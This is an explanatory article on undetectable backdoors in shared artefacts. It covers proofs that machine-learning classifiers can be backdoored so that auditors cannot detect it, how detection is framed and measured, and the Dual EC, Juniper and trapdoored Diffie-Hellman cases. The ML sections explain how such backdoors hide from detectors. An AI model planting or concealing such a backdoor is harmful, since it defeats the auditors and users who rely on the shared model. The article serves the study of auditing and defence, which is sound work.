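# Detecting undetectable backdoors in shared pretrained components and benchmark suites

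## What a hidden backdoor is and what an auditor can test

A backdoor is a hidden property of an object that gives whoever knows a secret some control that other users lack. It can do the most harm in a shared artefact, which one party makes once and many others reuse. Some shared artefacts are cryptographic constants. The US standards agency NIST published Dual EC, a random number generator with fixed constants, and many cryptographers suspect that the National Security Agency held a matching secret. Other shared artefacts are pretrained models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can upload an image classifier to Hugging Face, a public repository, and everyone else can download it immediately. Benchmarks are also shared artefacts. For example, researchers compare classifiers on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images in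 43 classes.

Everyone who uses a shared model or benchmark has the same copy, so a single flaw reaches all of them and an attacker needs to hide a backdoor only once. A flaw in a popular model goes into every product built on it, and a wrongly labelled test image shifts the score of every classifier tested on it. Users can seldom avoid this by building their own models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) observes that the cost of data, hardware, energy and expertise has left a few laboratories training models for everyone else.

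### What the maker of a model controls

A neural network multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes them through a simple curve or threshold. It repeats this layer after layer to produce an answer. If the answer is a label, such as "stop sign" or "approve the loan", the network is a classifier. Before training, the developer sets the weights to random numbers, which is called random initialisation. Training then runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Some methods keep the first layer random and train only the later layers. The developer then shares the final list of weights, often many millions of them, with no explanation of what each one does.

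An adversary can interfere at every stage of producing a model. *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), lists the training data, the random numbers, the training algorithm and the finished model as things an adversary may change.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. A bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that decides on loans. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications, finds the promised accuracy, and deploys it. Meanwhile, the firm sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

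Formally, the firm has two procedures. The first trains the classifier and outputs a backdoor key. The second uses the key to change any application slightly so that it gets the opposite decision. This change is the trigger. The bank's accuracy check was unlikely to catch the backdoor, because ordinary data almost never contains a trigger by chance.

### Accidents, unfound backdoors and proved ones

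People use the word "backdoor" loosely for situations that call for different responses. The loosest use includes weak spots that arise in classifiers by accident. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use a result about high-dimensional spaces to explain why these occur. If an input consists of 10,000 independent yes-or-no values and the classifier errs on 1% of all inputs, then about 99% of inputs are within roughly 300 flips of one that it gets wrong. Real data are not independent coin tosses, so they present this as a plausibility argument. Anyone can search for such weak spots, whereas using a backdoor requires its key, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoor can work with much smaller changes to the input.

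An unfound backdoor is one that somebody planted and that the detectors tried so far have missed. Most researchers who publish attacks claim to have built a backdoor of this kind. A research group builds a detector around some trace that existing attacks leave, the next attack suppresses the trace, and a better detector follows. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, who hand-crafted backdoors and asserted that these introduce no artefacts. Their evidence was that the backdoors beat the defences then available, so a new detector could overturn the claim.

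When a backdoor is proved undetectable under an assumption, the proof covers even detectors that nobody has invented yet, but it holds only under several conditions. The proof is about a method of making models, so it is not evidence that any particular model in a repository was made that way.

### Detection as a game

Proving anything about all detectors requires an exact definition of "detect". Cryptographers define it with a guessing game, and Choudhary and colleagues set out their version in full. A referee fixes a source of clean models and a method of backdooring them, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether the auditor receives a clean model or a backdoored one. The auditor may know the attack method in full, but not the key, the trigger or the random choices used to make this particular model. The auditor guesses which kind of model it is and wins if the guess is right.

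Pure guessing wins half the time, so the useful quantity is how far an auditor gets beyond that. The distinguishing advantage is the rate at which a detector flags backdoored objects minus the rate at which it flags clean ones. Take a detector that flags 30% of backdoored models and 18% of clean ones. Its advantage is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12. Over 100 rounds, with 50 models of each kind, it catches 15 of the backdoored models and correctly passes 41 of the clean ones, which makes 56 right answers where a coin would get about 50. (The chance of winning is always one half plus half the advantage.)

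An advantage of 0.12 can be even less useful in practice than it sounds. In a repository of 100,000 models, of which 100 carry a backdoor, the detector would flag 30 backdoored models and 17,982 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 600 would be genuine. A detector that flagged 12% of backdoored models and no clean ones would have the same advantage, but all its alarms would be genuine. A careful evaluation therefore reports both the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

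Measuring a detector's advantage, the difference between the shares of backdoored and clean models it flags, also takes many models. Choudhary and colleagues ran three published detectors against their own attack in nine combinations of network and dataset, with ten backdoored and ten clean models per combination. They report a mean advantage of 0.12, which they call close to random guessing. But they averaged the absolute differences, even though in several combinations a detector had flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. With samples that small, a detector that flagged 30% of all models at random would average about 0.16 by this method. The reported 0.12 is therefore nearly as consistent with detectors that are weak on this attack as with useless ones.

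### What the auditor may see

The outcome of the game depends on what the auditor can see. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, like a customer who rents a model over the internet. The auditor can't try every input, because even a 100-bit input has about 10³⁰ possible values. In a white-box audit, the auditor can read the whole model, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also give the auditor the training data.

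A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor who can only query the model can tell it from a clean one meaningfully better than by guessing. It is white-box undetectable if this is also true of efficient auditors who can inspect the whole model. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger, since a white-box auditor can run every black-box test and also examine the model's internals. For example, a backdoor that activates only on inputs with a valid digital signature can pass every efficient black-box audit and still be easy to see for someone who reads the network's structure.

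Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker auditor, who sees only averages such as the model's expected error. Anyone who chooses a model by its benchmark score is in roughly the same position.

### Computational and statistical undetectability

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. Goldwasser and colleagues require the advantage of every efficient algorithm to be negligible, meaning that as n grows, it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², and so on for every higher power of n. A backdoor that meets this standard is computationally undetectable. It may leave traces in the weights, but no efficient algorithm can use them to gain more than a negligible advantage.

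Not all proofs reach that standard. Choudhary and colleagues prove only that the advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, which they acknowledge is a weaker result. They have no formula for how fast it shrinks, so nobody can calculate from the theorem what advantage an auditor might have against a network of a given width.

Statistical undetectability places no limit on the auditor's computing power. It is measured by the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored models, which equals the largest advantage any test could achieve. If that distance is 0.01, an auditor with unlimited computing power and time flags backdoored models at most one percentage point more often than clean ones. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a bound of this type for networks whose first layer is a fixed random table that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number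 m. The distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so compressing a million numbers into a hundred would give a bound near 0.01. A bound of this size is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that gains a vanishing advantage of about the same size.

Hiding a backdoor with a statistical guarantee requires no unproven assumption, but giving its owner an ability that others lack does. In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, the key is a vector that can be added to any input with almost no change in the output, however different the two inputs are. Honest models of the same type also contain such vectors by chance, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could find one and still not know whether the model was backdoored. The construction counts as a backdoor only because the trainer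 already has such a vector, while the search for one is assumed to be too long for anyone else to finish.

### What a hardness assumption is worth

A hardness assumption is the belief that some mathematical problem has no efficient solution. Nobody has proved any of the assumptions in question, but they are trusted because capable people have tried to break them for years and failed.

The proofs all work by reduction. They assume that an efficient detector exists, then show how to encode an instance of the hard problem as a suspect model so that the detector's verdict gives the answer. The detector could therefore be used to solve the problem efficiently, so if no efficient solver exists, no efficient detector does either.

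Some assumptions are generic, such as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Others concern the difficulty of a specific problem. Several of the constructions rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical problem is to find the shortest step between two grid points, given only an awkward description of the grid. Bogdanov and colleagues note that researchers studied such problems at length while choosing encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers, and that an efficient solution would disrupt much of modern computing. Given that scrutiny, an auditor has little reason to expect an efficient solution.

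Choudhary and colleagues rely instead on Sparse PCA, the problem of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. The evidence that this problem is hard comes from its link to a well-studied conjecture about random graphs. But known algorithms solve it in less than exponential time, which is partly why their theorem gives a weaker guarantee. Backdoors described as "undetectable under standard assumptions" can therefore give the attacker quite different degrees of safety.

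### Clean compared with what?

Detection rates mean very little on their own. FeatureRE, one of the detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tested, flagged every backdoored model in two of the nine combinations, but it also flagged every clean model in them, so its advantage there was zero. Testing any claim that a detector works, or that a backdoor escapes it, requires a clean reference, which is a distribution of honestly made objects to compare with the suspect one.

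If the honest procedure fills a layer with independent draws from a normal distribution, an auditor knows exactly what clean weights should look like. A constant in a standard has no such reference, because there is only one specimen and no way to sample what an honest committee would have picked. Pretrained models are also difficult, because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training produces. Choudhary and colleagues construct a reference by taking one honestly trained classifier and adding random noise to some of its weights, small enough that its decisions should stay the same. They argue that any sound detector has to accept these noised models as clean, and their backdoored models are provably hard to distinguish from the noised ones.

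The argument holds for a detector that must accept every model that behaves well, but a repository can be stricter. If honest publishers do not add noise to finished weights, and if the noise is recognisable (which the proof does not settle), then a rule against noised models would stop the attack with little inconvenience to anyone honest. That rule would score zero in the game, because the clean models there also contain the noise.

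The same dependence limits every proof in the field. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as undetectable with respect to one named training procedure, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) keeps that wording. Bogdanov and colleagues object that in the 2024 paper even the honest models have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. An auditor who knows that a supplier's normal training produces no such circuits could be suspicious on finding them, and the theorem would still be true. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their white-box result. They call it a proof of concept because it covers methods that leave a random layer unchanged, whereas developers usually train the weights they initialised. If the training procedure changes, the proof no longer applies, and whether an auditor could find the backdoor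 is an open question.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. That follows if the untrusted party also chooses how to plant the backdoor, since one undetectable method is enough to rule out any guarantee of catching every backdoor. Detectors may still be useful against the attacks people actually carry out. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position using statistics in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They prove that no detector can work universally, without any knowledge of the adversary, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They add that detection in specific scenarios remains possible and has succeeded.

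## The Dual EC random number generator

Dual EC is a published algorithm with two published constants. An auditor can read all of it and still not know whether the people who chose the constants kept the secret number that relates one constant to the other.

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. They collect a little physical randomness and stretch it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator holds a secret number, its state, from which it computes its outputs and its next state. Programs keep some outputs secret as keys and send others over the network unencrypted as nonces, which only have to be different each time. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC* that anyone who learns one state can compute every later one, so it must be impossible to work out the state from the outputs.

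### How the generator works

Dual EC does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a fixed equation. Adding two points on the curve gives another point on the curve, and sP means the sum of s copies of P. A computer can calculate sP quickly from s and P, but nobody knows an efficient way to find s from P and sP. Finding s is called the discrete logarithm problem for elliptic curves, and much of modern cryptography depends on its being hard. On P-256, the smallest of the three curves in the standard, each coordinate is a 256-bit number.

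The standard fixes two points, P and Q. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, described the generator in three steps, starting from a state s:

1. Compute sP and call its x-coordinate r.
2. Compute rQ, take its x-coordinate, drop the top 16 bits and output the other 240 bits (30 bytes).
3. Compute rP. Its x-coordinate is the next state.

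Steps 2 and 3 multiply the same secret number r by two different points. A number d such that P = dQ is therefore a backdoor key. Someone who knows d can read nearly all of the x-coordinate of rQ from the output, and then use the curve's equation to find the y-coordinate. Multiplying the point by d gives d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP, and the x-coordinate of rP is the next state.

The 16 dropped bits hardly slow the key holder down. They have 65,536 possible values, and only about half of those, roughly 32,768, correspond to points on the curve. The key holder can compute the generator's next output from each candidate and compare it with a little more of the real output to find the right one. In all of Shumow and Ferguson's experiments, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*,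 needed about 3.7 seconds on a single processor core for a search of this kind. Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping half of the bits instead, which would leave around 2¹²⁸ values, too many for any computer to try.

### A version small enough to check by hand

The same trick works with powers of whole numbers instead of multiples of points, if we replace every result with its remainder after division by 23. Let Q = 5 and let the secret d be 3. Then 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, so P = 10. P and Q are public, but only the maker knows d.

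Suppose the state is 4 and all remainders are taken after division by 23. The generator computes r, the remainder of 10⁴, which is 18. It outputs the remainder of 5¹⁸, which is 6, and its new state is the remainder of 10¹⁸, which is 9. An eavesdropper sees only the 6. The key holder cubes it to get 216, whose remainder is 9, the generator's new state. The key holder can then calculate the next output, 12, before the generator produces it.

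In this small version, anyone can find d by trying powers of 5, because the third power is 10. But someone who finds d still can't tell whether the maker got 10 by cubing 5 or chose it at random.

### What the points can and cannot reveal

The curve has a prime number of points, as Shumow and Ferguson note, so some d with P = dQ exists for every possible choice of P and Q. The existence of d for the standard's points is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing.

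Q looks the same whether or not anyone knows the secret d. An honest committee might pick Q at random, while a dishonest one might pick a random secret number k, publish Q = kP, and easily calculate d from k. Each point is kP for exactly one k, so both methods make every point equally likely. No test on the points can therefore do better than guessing which method was used, whatever computing power the auditor has. An auditor with unlimited power could calculate d, but would still not know whether anyone else had it.

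Shumow and Ferguson replaced Q with a point whose secret they had chosen and used that secret to recover the generator's state. This proved that the attack works for anyone who has d, the corresponding secret for the standard's Q. They also pointed out that the standard did not explain how Q had been chosen. They did not claim that anyone had d, and one slide reads "WHAT WE ARE NOT SAYING: NIST intentionally put a back door in this PRNG".

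NIST kept the algorithm. In a letter to the security writer Bruce Schneier, who had warned against Dual EC in *Wired*, it said it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. That was probably true, but it was a poor reason to keep the algorithm, because examining the points could not have produced such evidence. Conclusive proof would be d itself, since anyone can check that P = dQ, but someone using d to read other people's traffic would have no reason to publish it. NIST could have avoided the problem by choosing a new Q through an open procedure that prevented anyone from knowing d.

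### The evidence from documents

Most of the evidence about where the points came from is in emails, slides and leaks. Bernstein and colleagues reproduce an October 2004 exchange in which John Kelsey, one of the standard's two named authors at NIST, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that July, answered that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". Anyone holding that private key could compute d. Johnson added that Q could also be generated the way standard base points are, but that NSA had rejected this and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

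Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) quotes slides in which Kelsey later wrote that P and Q came "ultimately from designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA". By his account, NSA told the standards committee that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. If Johnson was right, somebody at NSA had the secret when they made Q, though they may not have kept it.

Several people outside NSA saw the danger before NIST published the standard in June 2006. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, filed a provisional patent application in January 2005 that described the backdoor and ways to avoid it. According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported the attack to the American standards body ANSI that year.

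Early public criticism was about a different flaw, a measurable bias in the output. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper demonstrating the bias in March 2006, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his attack in May. Anyone could check these results, because detecting the bias doesn't require knowing d. NIST did not change the output length, although Bernstein and colleagues point out that the obvious repair, outputting far fewer bits per step, would also have closed the backdoor.

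The case against NSA became much stronger in September 2013, when the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 standard. The article did not name Dual EC, but it described the weakness as one that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007. In December, Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, its cryptographic software library. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

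NIST (2013) responded to the September reports by reopening the standard for public comment. On 21 April 2014 it published *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014), which omitted the algorithm, and it made the removal final in 2015. Even then, NIST referred only to concerns that the algorithm "might contain a weakness". Kelsey (2015) was blunter in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, admitting that NIST had had many reasons to reject or modify Dual EC but had left it in.

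Together, the documents make a deliberate backdoor by far the most likely explanation, but nobody has published d. The documents are evidence about what people did and intended, and most of this evidence did not become public until at least seven years after the standard came out.

### Why few users made their own points

A user who distrusted NSA's points could in principle generate new ones. After the committee discussed the possible backdoor, NIST added an appendix to its draft explaining how. But NIST recommended against generating new points and required the published ones in any product certified under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic products.

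Many vendors kept the standard's points because replacing them would have meant losing the certificate that their customers needed. Checkoway and colleagues quote RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, who said in 2014 that the market for the company's encryption tools had increasingly shrunk to the federal government and its suppliers, and that using Dual EC as a default had helped RSA meet certification requirements.

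It is hard to say whether anybody intended this. Bernstein and colleagues found that the certification rule was already in a draft of June 2004, before the section on alternative points existed, and nobody changed it when that section was added. This could have been an oversight. Richard George, a former technical director at NSA, said in 2014 that he had told the people writing the standard to let others use any parameters they wanted, but the rule had the opposite effect.

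New points also protect only people who can trust whoever generated them. A company that generates its own Q and ships it in a product may know the matching d, which would leave its customers as exposed to the company as everyone else was to NSA.

### What an attack on web traffic costs

Shumow and Ferguson assumed that the attacker sees a long enough run of output, but real programs do not always provide one. Checkoway and colleagues therefore tested the attack on TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. When a connection opens, the server sends 28 random bytes unencrypted, usually along with a session identifier of up to 32 bytes. It then uses the same generator to produce a secret key. An eavesdropper who recovers the generator's state from the public bytes can run it forward, calculate the secret key and decrypt the connection, even from a recording made years earlier.

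They did not know d for the official points, so they chose a secret, calculated a new Q from it and installed that Q in four software libraries. The table gives the longest time each attack took on a 16-processor cluster.

| Library | What the attacker has to guess | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 bits, at up to 30 possible positions | about 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
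| Windows SChannel, earlier connections also recorded | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| Windows SChannel, one connection only | about 34 bits | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL after repair, process number and counter known | 16 bits and the time in microseconds | about 1 second |
| OpenSSL after repair, process number unknown | 16 bits, the time and a 15-bit process number | 83 minutes |

The differences come from programming choices that look harmless. The C version of BSAFE saved unused random bytes for later, so its public bytes always included one complete output block. The Java version exposed only 28 bytes in a row, so the attacker had to guess two more. OpenSSL mixed the time, the process number and a counter into the state before each request, and every unknown bit of the counter doubles the attacker's work. The electricity for most of the other attacks would cost between $0.00001 and $1.

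OpenSSL's certified version could not run Dual EC because a faulty self-test shut the generator down as soon as it started. The standard tests missed the fault because it did not appear in test mode. Checkoway and colleagues had to repair the library before they could attack it.

They also searched the internet for vulnerable servers. Of the 21.8 million that responded properly, 720 sent the identifying mark of BSAFE for Java. Administrators can switch that mark off, and the C version does not send one by default, so the count is a poor estimate of how many servers used Dual EC.

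The experiments settled whether someone who generated their own parameters could recover the generator's state in practice. In May 2014 George said that he had challenged critics to do this and that nobody had, but Checkoway and colleagues had posted their results the month before. They measured the work needed to use a key, and stated plainly that they were not estimating the probability that NSA had one.

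NIST had also made a change that helped a key holder. In March 2007 it added the generator's third step, which updates the state after each output. Without this step, a program that mixed extra input into the state could often defeat the backdoor, because the key holder could calculate rP but not the corresponding multiple of P once the extra input had changed r. NIST's official reason for the step was to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler design would have given that protection without repairing the backdoor. The change mattered less in practice, because none of the attacks in the table depended on it.

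### Juniper's replaced constant

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which companies use to run virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links between offices or to staff at home. In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, but used its own Q. After the 2013 leaks, Juniper assured customers that they were safe because it had generated its own points and because ScreenOS passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, X9.31, before using it.

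Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. Its loop was supposed to count up to 32, but the routine that called Dual EC had already set the same counter to 32, so the loop never ran and ScreenOS output raw Dual EC data. The 2008 release had also lengthened the nonces in VPN connections from 20 bytes to 32, which exposed a complete output block. The attack would have been infeasible with 20 bytes.

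In 2012, an intruder gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced Q, changing little else besides the expected output of the built-in self-test. Juniper shipped the new constant in its official releases until December 2015, when it announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code". Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues could not identify the intruder. They bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q whose secret they knew, and decrypted VPN connections using only the recorded traffic of each one.

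No test of the output could have revealed the swap, because the numbers look equally random with either Q to anyone who lacks the matching d. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS did not notice that X9.31 never ran, although the fault was visible in the code. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in that routine also missed it. Comparing one release with the next shows that Q changed, but not whether anybody knows the d for either value.

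Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues still treat the intruder's knowledge of d as an assumption, though a very safe one, since there is little other reason to break into a company and change Q. They are much less sure about the original Q, because Juniper has never explained how it was generated. Juniper first restored the original Q, and agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' findings.

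## Shared Diffie-Hellman primes

Dual EC's constants are dangerous only if somebody kept the matching secret, but a shared constant can put its users at risk even when its maker was honest and no secret exists. In Diffie-Hellman key exchange, millions of servers use the same few large prime numbers to agree on encryption keys. Anyone with enough computing power for one very large calculation on such a prime can read the traffic of everyone who relies on it. A dishonest maker can also construct a prime for which that calculation takes thousands of times less computation, and nobody knows a practical way to recognise such a prime.

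### How two computers agree on a key

Diffie-Hellman lets two computers agree on a secret number even if an eavesdropper records everything they send. Both start from a public prime p and base g. Suppose p = 23 and g = 5. The computers replace every result with its remainder after division by 23, as in the small version of Dual EC. Alice picks a secret exponent, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. Bob picks 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. Alice then raises Bob's 17 to the power 6, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 7. Both get 12, because both have calculated the remainder of 5⁴².

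The eavesdropper has seen 8 and 17 but neither exponent. Working out the exponent 7 from 17 is a discrete logarithm problem, like finding d in Dual EC, but with powers of whole numbers instead of multiples of points. Many whole numbers split into small prime factors, a weakness that an attacker can use.

### Why an attacker can work ahead

The eavesdropper first makes a table of the exponents that produce small primes. In the example, 5² leaves a remainder of 2, so the exponent for 2 is 2. Alice's number is 8 = 2 × 2 × 2, so her exponent is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Bob's number, 17, is prime, but multiplying it by 5 gives 85, which leaves a remainder of 16, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 2. The exponent for 16 is 8, and multiplying by 5 added 1 to Bob's exponent, so his exponent is 7. The same table works on every later exchange that uses 23 and 5.

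For primes of realistic size, the best known method is the number field sieve. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), divide it into four stages:

1. Polynomial selection: find polynomials that suit the prime p.
2. Sieving: try huge numbers of small inputs and keep those for which the polynomials give values that split into small primes. Each success gives an equation linking the exponents of those primes.
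3. Linear algebra: solve all the equations together, which produces the table.
4. Descent: express the number that Alice or Bob sent in terms of entries in the table.

Only the fourth stage uses the messages Alice and Bob send, so an attacker can finish the first three before they communicate. This is precomputation, a large computation done once on a shared parameter so that each later attack on its users takes little work. Mathematical cryptographers knew about it, but Adrian and colleagues think system builders had mostly missed it. Early articles may have misled them by reporting that the fourth stage took as much computation as the rest.

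Adrian and colleagues measured the difference on three 512-bit primes. For each prime, the first three stages took about a week and roughly 89,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), two-thirds of it on linear algebra. A single 36-core server then needed a median of 70 seconds to find an exponent. A 2019 revision of their paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, reports that newer software and hardware had cut the week to about two days.

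### Logjam

US export rules in the 1990s limited some products to 512-bit keys, and many servers kept the option long after the rules lapsed. Modern browsers never request primes of that size. In March 2015, 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular domains still accepted these "export-grade" keys, and 92.3% of those sites used one of two primes. One was built into the Apache web server, and the other was the default in an encryption module called mod_ssl.

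Adrian and colleagues found an attack, which they named Logjam, that makes browsers use export-grade keys without detecting the change. The attacker sits between browser and server and alters the browser's opening message so that it requests an export-grade exchange. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and signs its message, but the signature doesn't cover the type of exchange, so the browser treats the message as part of an ordinary one. The attacker must then find the server's exponent before the browser times out. Some programs wait indefinitely, and an attacker could keep Firefox waiting by sending warning messages, which Firefox ignored. With tables for the two common primes, the researchers could compromise connections to more than 7% of the popular sites.

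A few servers used 512-bit primes even for normal connections, so an eavesdropper could decrypt the traffic without altering it. The researchers demonstrated this on test connections to the FBI's website, which used a default prime from the OpenSSL library until April 2015. Browser makers responded to Logjam by rejecting short primes, but 1024-bit primes remained common.

### The price of a 1024-bit prime

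Adrian and colleagues could only estimate the resources needed for the first three stages with an honest 1024-bit prime. In 2015 they estimated 45 million core-years, or hundreds of millions of dollars for special hardware that could finish in a year. In 2019 they lowered this to about 6 million core-years and $13 million, partly because another team had completed a 768-bit calculation in 2016 using about 5,000 core-years, while Adrian and colleagues had predicted around 37,000. They warn that such estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, the US programme that includes NSA's codebreaking had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012, so it could probably have afforded either amount. After the first three stages, each exponent would take about 30 core-days, which an attacker could spread over many machines.

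In spring 2015 the researchers also scanned the internet to see how many servers such an attacker could read.

| Servers | With one common 1024-bit prime | With ten |
|---|---|---|
| Popular websites, by eavesdropping only | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Popular websites, if the attacker can also alter messages | 37.1% | 56.1% |
| VPN servers (IKEv1) | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| VPN servers (IKEv2) | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| SSH servers, used for remote logins | 25.7% | 25.7% |

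IKEv1 and IKEv2 are versions of Internet Key Exchange, which many VPNs use to set up their keys. The VPN and SSH figures are all for one prime, Oakley Group 2, so an attacker who prepared it and the most common web prime would have most of the capability the table describes. The VPN percentages exclude the 56% of responding servers that accepted none of the researchers' test proposals. The SSH figure is an estimate based on imitating one version of a popular program.

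Documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicate that the NSA was decrypting VPN traffic on a large scale, with a target of 100,000 keys an hour. The decryption system needed both sides of the opening handshake, as a discrete logarithm attack would. Adrian and colleagues consider this consistent with a break of 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman but not proof of one, since the NSA also had other methods, such as planting software on VPN devices.

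The designers of Oakley Group 2 derived its prime from the digits of π, which leaves little room for a hidden weakness but doesn't protect against precomputation. An auditor could still have judged that danger in advance from the prime's length and the number of servers using it, both of which anyone can measure. But nobody can tell from a prime whether someone has already done the precomputation.

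### A prime built around a hidden polynomial

A dishonest maker can greatly reduce the computation needed for the first three stages. Sieving takes a lot of computation because the polynomials seldom give values that factor entirely into small primes. Smaller values do so more often, and polynomials with smaller coefficients give smaller values.

For an ordinary prime p, the attacker has to use whatever polynomials can be derived from p. One simple method is to write p in some base and use its digits as coefficients. In base 100, the prime 1,299,709 has the digits 1, 29, 97 and 9, which gives x³ + 29x² + 97x + 9. The prime 1,000,003 gives x³ + 3, whose coefficients are much smaller. If a prime has a polynomial with unusually small coefficients, the attacker can use a faster version of the algorithm, called the special number field sieve.

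The special form of 1,000,003 is easy to see. In 1992 the mathematician Daniel Gordon showed how a maker could hide such a form by choosing the polynomial first and calculating the prime from it. For example, the maker could choose x³ + 2 and two secret numbers, 23 and 18. Then 23³ + 2 × 18³ = 23,831, which is prime and shows no obvious pattern. The polynomials x³ + 2 and 18x − 23 have a common root modulo 23,831, which the sieve needs. The maker publishes only the prime and keeps the two polynomials as the backdoor key.

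An auditor who guesses the polynomial x³ + 2 can find its roots modulo 23,831 and check whether one of them equals a ratio of two small numbers, here 23/18. How well the trapdoor is hidden therefore depends on how many possible polynomials there are to try.

Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, tested the idea on a 1024-bit prime p. They chose a polynomial of degree six with coefficients of up to 11 bits, which leaves slightly more than 2⁸⁰ possibilities. They also made both coefficients of the second polynomial large, because a simple one such as x − 100 would affect the leading digits of p and make the search much shorter. The resulting prime looks random and took only 12 core-hours to produce. Its p − 1 has a 160-bit prime factor, as was usual for primes used in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA).

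That factor lets anyone attack the prime directly in about 2⁸⁰ simple steps, with no trapdoor. Testing one candidate polynomial takes longer than one of these steps, so finding the trapdoor by this search would take more work than breaking the prime without it. This is why Fried and colleagues say that detection seems out of reach. They looked for a better search and did not find one, but they have not proved that a fast detector would solve some well-studied hard problem, so somebody could still find a fast detector.

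In principle, trapdoored primes are easier to expose than Dual EC's points. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could learn nothing from those points about how NSA chose them. The same auditor could try all 2⁸⁰ polynomials on a suspect prime, and a match would be very strong evidence of a trapdoor. With these settings, Gordon's method can produce at most about 2⁴²⁰ primes, out of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of that length, so a randomly chosen prime would almost never have such polynomials.

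Once they had the polynomials, Fried and colleagues needed about a month for sieving and another for linear algebra on academic machines, or about 400 core-years in total. They could then find an individual exponent in 80 minutes. If the 2019 estimate for a 1024-bit prime without a trapdoor is roughly right, the trapdoor reduced the work by a factor of more than ten thousand.

Cryptographers had debated this risk when NIST was drafting the DSA standard. Most members of a panel at Eurocrypt 1992 thought an undetectable trapdoor would be difficult to build. That was reasonable for the 512-bit primes and the algorithms of the time, which left a trapdoor's designer too few polynomials to choose from. NIST's standard suggested generating primes from a published random seed so that others could repeat the process, but it made publishing the seed optional. Fried and colleagues argue that making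 it mandatory would have been more cautious. They consider dismissing the risk a mistake even from the viewpoint of the 1990s, because researchers already knew that the special number field sieve would soon be feasible for primes of 512 or 1024 bits. The difficulties a designer seemed to face in 1992 also turned out to be easy to get around.

### Looking for trapdoored primes in use

Fried and colleagues neither show nor claim that anyone is using trapdoored primes. They searched 11,658 primes from SSH servers, 68,126 from web servers and about two million from PGP, a system for encrypting email. They found no trapdoors, but their method could only find badly hidden polynomials, so this is very weak evidence against trapdoors in primes made by someone careful.

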